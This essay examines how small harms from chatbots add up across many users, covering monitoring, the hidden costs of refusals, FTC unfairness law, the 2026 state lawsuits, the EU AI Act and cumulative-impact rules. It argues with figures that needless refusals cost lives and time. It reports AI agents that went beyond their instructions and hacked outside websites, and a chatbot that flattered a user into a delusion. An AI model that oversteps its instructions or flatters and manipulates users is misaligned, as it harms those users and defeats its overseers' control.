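A developer that can change its model after release doesn't have to get everything right beforehand. It does need a measure of the total harm, some idea of what that total would have been without the model, and the ability to act before much harm is done. A navigation company has all three because it can see within minutes that cars are slowing down.

For rare serious harm, reports arrive much more slowly. Suppose a new version of a chatbot gives a hundred million replies a day and doubles the rate of some injury, from one in ten million replies to two. Injuries rise from ten a day to twenty. A developer that heard about every injury would notice within days. If it hears about only one in a hundred, after a hundred days it will have received about 20 reports instead of the expected 10. By then the new version will have caused about a thousand extra injuries.

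Li and colleagues suggest looking for patterns that come before the injury, such as repeated agreement without good reason, increasingly narrow recommendations, or the use of a weakness the user revealed in another context. They want users to be able to report a whole series of replies without identifying one offending sentence. They also warn that the remedy has to fit the pattern. Limiting the length of conversations won't help if the problem is what the chatbot remembers between them, and research on social media suggests that showing people opposing views doesn't always help.

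Monitoring has its own dangers, because a company may have to read months of very personal conversations to find out that a chatbot has been reinforcing someone's delusion. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, obtaining consent and deleting records quickly, since a safety system that builds psychological profiles would create a new risk.

Monitoring is less intrusive for harms that build up across people. For example, a company can measure how often its model favours a candidate without recording which voters asked. Harms to one person over time are harder to watch for without intruding, because they depend on the order of that person's conversations.

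Often no company knows the total effect. Neumann and Singh point out that each party in the chain of companies behind an AI product can typically observe only the part it manages. Competitors, too, see only their own part. If three chatbots each push voters slightly towards the same candidate, each company may find an effect too small to worry about, and nobody will add the three together unless the companies share their figures or the law requires them to report the data.

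### Refusals add up too

All four remedies can lead a model to withhold replies, which also has a downside. A refusal that slightly inconveniences one person is as easy to dismiss as a reply that slightly harms one. A developer that counts the small harms of answering but ignores the small losses from refusing is still making one of Parfit's mistakes.

Suppose a hundred million people a year ask a chatbot whether they can safely take two common medicines together. The answer saves each of them the twenty minutes it would take to reach a pharmacist. But it occasionally misleads someone with an unusual medical history, and twenty people a year die as a result, each losing 40 years of life. Each year, refusing to answer would save 800 years of life but add about 3,800 years of waiting. If avoiding a minute of waiting is worth a fifth of a minute of life, the benefit of answering nearly equals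 the harm.

Refusing can cause deaths too, because not everyone who gets a refusal will call a pharmacist. If one in four million of them guesses instead, takes a dangerous combination and dies, the refusals cause 25 deaths a year, five more than the answers did. Even someone who gives no weight to the minutes saved by answering would then have a reason not to refuse.

A developer is also likely to underestimate deaths that result from refusals. When someone dies after following a chatbot's advice, their family may find the conversation and show it to a lawyer or a journalist, but if the chatbot refused to help, the conversation contains only a polite suggestion to ask a professional. This makes the harm from refusing even harder to see than most of the harms that Li and colleagues think people neglect.

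In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI wanted people to have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety, and it reserved its strictest rules for cases where it thought them necessary for the broad range of users. But when two of those rules conflicted, the model's default was to do nothing. That default is reasonable if a mistaken refusal does little harm. The amount of harm depends on how many people make the request and what they do next, which the model can't learn from a single conversation.

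Refusals withhold useful replies, which is a strong objection to treating large numbers alone as a reason for caution. In additive cases, scale multiplies the benefits as much as the harms, so a reply worth giving once is worth giving a hundred million times. The objection is much weaker against restricting replies whose harm grows faster than their benefit. When 1,000 drivers ask, keeping 700 of them off the side street deprives them of nothing, because the street would have jammed if all 1,000 had taken it. Keeping the other 300 off it as well would waste 1,500 minutes an hour.

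So the developer should look for the smallest restriction that prevents the harm, and often the AI doesn't need to refuse. It can send drivers another way, or tell people about the medicines and warn them which conditions make the combination dangerous. Li and colleagues similarly think that more restrictive measures need stronger evidence of harm, and that a company should count what these measures take away from the users who benefit. If the warning prevents 15 of the 20 deaths and takes each reader ten seconds, it saves 600 years of life a year and takes up about 32 years of reading time.

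## Laws that count small harms to many people

A rule for a single conversation can reflect scale only if the developer has already considered it, and a developer may have little reason to. Governments can add up small harms themselves or require companies to do so, and several laws already provide for this.

Suppose a shopping chatbot tends to recommend one brand of batteries over an equally good, slightly cheaper one because the more expensive brand appears more often in its training data. Each of its 50 million users pays an extra four cents a year without noticing, and together they lose $2 million a year. American regulators have accepted since at least 1980 that such trivial losses can be added up, whatever philosophers conclude about the question.

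### The American test for unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American agency that enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. By the FTC's own account, in the 1970s it misused the word "unfair" to act against whatever it thought violated public policy, which alarmed Congress. The FTC responded in 1980 with a policy statement that made injury to consumers the main test. An injury makes a practice unfair if it meets three conditions:

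- it is substantial;
- the practice doesn't produce benefits to consumers or competition that outweigh it;
- consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

Congress wrote these conditions into the statute in 1994.

The 1980 statement excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms", but under a footnote, an injury can count as substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people" or creates a serious chance of concrete harm. "Trivial" therefore seems to apply to the total harm, not each person's share, so four cents per person could still count.

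In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that the pest-control company had caused substantial injury by raising annual fees it had promised to keep fixed for about 200,000 customers. Orkin collected more than $7 million extra over four years, or about $9 a year from each customer. The yearly total was close to that in the battery example, but each customer lost about 200 times as much, so the case doesn't settle whether four cents is enough.

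In a later case, *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010), a company's users did most of the visible harm. Its website, Qchex, produced cheques for anyone who entered the details of a bank account, without properly checking that the person had a right to use the account. According to Judge McKeown's opinion, Qchex froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud in six years. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 cheques worth over $402 million, more than half the value of all the cheques drawn through the site.

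The average cheque was for about $2,600, so these weren't tiny losses, but McKeown cited the rule about small harms to many people. Qchex argued that its users created the cheques, because nothing happened without their input. McKeown answered that other people's contributions don't "magically erase the role of the aggregator". A company can be liable for helping other people's schemes if the injury was a predictable consequence, even if it didn't know about the harm. Much of this reasoning would apply to a chatbot, so its developer would find it hard to argue that harmful replies are the users' work because the users wrote the prompts.

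The court also accepted that the injury was substantial even though nobody could say exactly how many of the cheques were fraudulent. That standard is much easier to meet than the one applied to the servicemen exposed to fallout, who each had to prove what had caused their own illness, which most failed to do.

Qchex also argued that the victims would have had trouble anyway, because criminals already had their bank details. McKeown replied that it is "no defense" to say that someone else would have harmed the victims. This is close to Parfit's 1984 view of the two gunmen, and it conflicts with his later view that neither gunman harms a victim whom the other would have killed. McKeown also doubted that the criminals could have used the details without Qchex, so the case didn't depend on that principle alone. The Ninth Circuit, which decided the case, later amended its opinion.

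The trial court had ordered Qchex to give up $535,358 in revenue, just over 0.1% of the value of the suspect cheques. Such orders have been harder to get since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that the power the FTC had usually relied on to recover money in court covers only injunctions. The FTC now has to use slower procedures.

### Would four cents be unfair?

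The batteries probably meet the condition that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Any user could compare prices, but few would take a minute to save four cents, and under the 1980 statement some precautions are too expensive to be practicable.

Weighing the benefits is harder, because only the benefits of the practice itself count, and the result depends on how the practice is defined. If the practice is recommending a more expensive brand that is no better, it may have no benefits, even if the chatbot saves each user 50 cents' worth of time a year and so does $25 million of good against $2 million of harm. The developer could stop making these recommendations without taking the chatbot away from anyone.

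The FTC also considers the expense of a remedy and any harm it would do to innovation. If the developer could correct the recommendations for $100,000, the case for requiring the correction would be strong. A correction that cost $10 million and lasted only a year would do more harm than the batteries.

Financial harm meets this test most easily. According to the 1980 statement, emotional and other subjective harms won't ordinarily make a practice unfair. The users who felt slightly less satisfied with their friends after three weeks of flattery would therefore have a weaker case than the battery buyers, even if they had lost something more important. A reader tired of similar stories would have almost no case.

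### The 2026 inquiries and lawsuits

The FTC is now investigating AI companies, but nothing it has made public shows that it is adding up small losses. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. In the preceding months, companies had disclosed that some of their AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the inquiry began in the summer.

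On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, among other subjects (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). It had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies.

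These are ways of gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit. Judging by the subjects, the FTC seems most interested in serious incidents and misleading claims, but the documents about safeguards might include tests of how often a model flatters people or gives them bad advice. The agency also has authority over how companies charge customers, so it could investigate a loss of a few cents.

Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Iowa, Arizona and six other states sued on 14 October under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's petition also cites lawsuits by parents who blame ChatGPT for their children's deaths.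 As reported, the suits rely much more on severe injuries to individuals and misleading claims about safety than on a sum of small harms.

When announcing the suit, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. "We refuse to accept that," Bird said. Taken literally, Bird's position is stricter than the FTC's test, under which an injury isn't unfair if the same practice produces larger benefits. Her position is more persuasive if OpenAI could have prevented the injuries while keeping the benefits.

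In its defence, OpenAI said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That figure is relevant to small harms spread over all teenagers, but it is weak evidence about severe ones, because the average could be that low even if a few teenagers use the chatbot for hours.

Florida's suit, filed in June, comes closer to alleging summed harm. Most of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns named people, including several who killed themselves or others. It also describes Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI researcher who examined the conversations found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The harm in his case built up over many replies, but only one person suffered it.

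The complaint also alleges cognitive decline among users in general. It cites an MIT Media Lab experiment in which people who wrote essays with AI showed weaker brain connectivity, and other studies in which students who relied on ChatGPT reasoned worse. If ChatGPT made millions of Floridians think slightly less clearly, the total harm could be large. But weaker connectivity during an assisted task may only mean that the task was easier. Florida would need evidence that the effect lasts after people stop using ChatGPT, and an estimate of its size among the state's users.

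The conduct alleged in Florida's complaint against OpenAI fits aggregate harm better than the injuries do. The complaint lists ten unfair practices, such as failing to warn people or offering a product without enough safety testing. All ten concern decisions about the product rather than single replies, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether the copies of a model are one agent or many.

A court has to decide again how to count acts when it sets the penalty. Florida law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The maximum is trivial for OpenAI if releasing a dangerous product counts as one violation, but it is $10 billion if each of a million users counts as a separate violation.

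Florida also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares, such as public health. This claim could cover emergent harm, because the injury is to the public and needn't be broken down into injuries to separate people. But some judges are wary of applying nuisance law to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against a maker of opioid painkillers.

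### Scale in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes scale into account before any harm occurs. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model.

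The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate other models, partly on the basis of how many users they have. Developers of these models have to:

- evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU;
- report serious incidents;
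- protect the models against theft and attack.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the rules for AI used in hiring or education.

The requirement to assess risks across the EU is the closest any of these laws comes to making developers add up small harms. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, gives more detail and requires signatories to examine four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first covers slight help to thousands of attackers, and the second covers a chatbot that manipulates millions of voters.

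But the definition leaves out much aggregate harm because it covers only risks specific to advanced capabilities. A simple model with 50 million users could recommend the more expensive batteries or make the mistake about rice, just as an advanced one could. Such errors may do more harm when an advanced model makes them because more people use it, but its popularity doesn't make the risk specific to its capabilities.

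The duty to report incidents also misses small harms spread across many people. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. An update that makes 25,000 people slightly less willing to apologize may never cause an incident that has to be reported.

A separate part of the Act bans some manipulative AI systems, whatever their size. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and distort people's behaviour by "appreciably" impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or group. The ban has applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

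The Act's preamble counts harms that accumulate over time, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices list cumulative effects, scale and duration among the factors that make harm significant. A chatbot that used deceptive techniques to isolate a user from friends over six months could break the law even if no single conversation did much harm.

It is less clear whether many tiny losses can add up to significant harm to a group. The words "group of persons" allow that reading, and the guidelines' reference to scale supports it. But severity is also a factor, and a loss of four cents is not severe.

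The battery recommendation would probably fall outside the ban for a different reason. A slight error caused by training data isn't a purposefully manipulative technique. Even if the developer had the chatbot invent a deadline to hurry people into buying, the ban would apply only if the trick appreciably impaired their judgement. The law may allow regulators to add up small harms, but it gives them no obvious way to add up 50 million impairments that each fall below that threshold.

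### A rule that counted other people's acts

An American environmental rule was once broader than either of these laws. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. Regulations from 1978 required these studies to cover cumulative impacts, defined as the effects of a project added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, no matter who carried them out. Such impacts could result from actions that were "individually minor but collectively significant".

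For example, suppose ten data centres in one valley each need a federal permit, and each would make the air slightly worse. An agency considering the tenth couldn't treat its pollution as negligible without looking at the other nine. It could still approve the project, since the law only required it to study the effects. Parfit wanted the drivers in his polluted city to consider their combined pollution in roughly the same way, although he would also have wanted them to repair their cars.

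The White House council responsible for the regulations removed the definition in 2020 and restored it in 2022. In 2025, after an executive order by President Trump, it removed all its regulations under the Act. Agencies still have to consider reasonably foreseeable effects. But in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that they don't have to study the effects of separate projects and told judges to defer to agencies about how far a study should go. California's guidelines for its own environmental law still contain almost the same words about minor and collectively significant projects.

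Even at its strongest, the federal rule would have applied to data centres but not to what chatbots write, because a company needs no federal permit to recommend batteries.

### Who has to do the adding

The laws differ most in who has to find the total, and how much that person has to prove.

| Law | Who adds up the harm | Evidence needed | Does emergent harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC unfairness test | The FTC, which may have to convince a court | Injury that has happened or is likely, and that outweighs the benefits | Yes, if one company's practice helps to cause it and it injures consumers |
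| EU duties on systemic risk | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | A reasonable assessment of foreseeable risks | Yes, if the risk is specific to advanced models |
| EU ban on manipulation | National regulators | A manipulative technique, impaired decisions and likely significant harm | Only if it results from those decisions |
| US environmental rule, before its removal | The federal agency approving a project | A forecast that includes other people's projects | Yes, if it affects the environment |

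The FTC is the only one of these regulators likely to act on the batteries. But it would first have to discover the problem, and users who don't notice losing four cents won't complain. The developer can find it much more easily, by comparing the prices of the products its chatbot recommends with those of equally good ones. An EU-style duty to look for such losses would therefore work well alongside an American-style test of whether they are unfair, provided the duty wasn't limited to risks from advanced capabilities.

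The environmental rule was the only one that expressly required anyone to add up the acts of unrelated people. Suppose ten companies' chatbots each cost the same 50 million users four cents per person a year. The users lose $20 million a year, but an FTC case against any one company would concern only $2 million of that. Judging each company separately matters more when harm has a threshold. If three navigation apps each send 200 cars an hour down a street that can take 300, the street jams. It would still jam if any one app stopped, so each company could say that its own practice made no difference.

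McKeown's reply to Qchex suggests that this excuse might fail, because a company that helps cause an injury can't defend itself by pointing to someone else who would have caused it anyway. No court appears to have applied that reasoning to AI companies whose products are harmful only in combination. To bring such a case, the FTC would need figures from all three. It can demand documents from several companies at once, as it did in October, so it could calculate a total that none of them could calculate alone.
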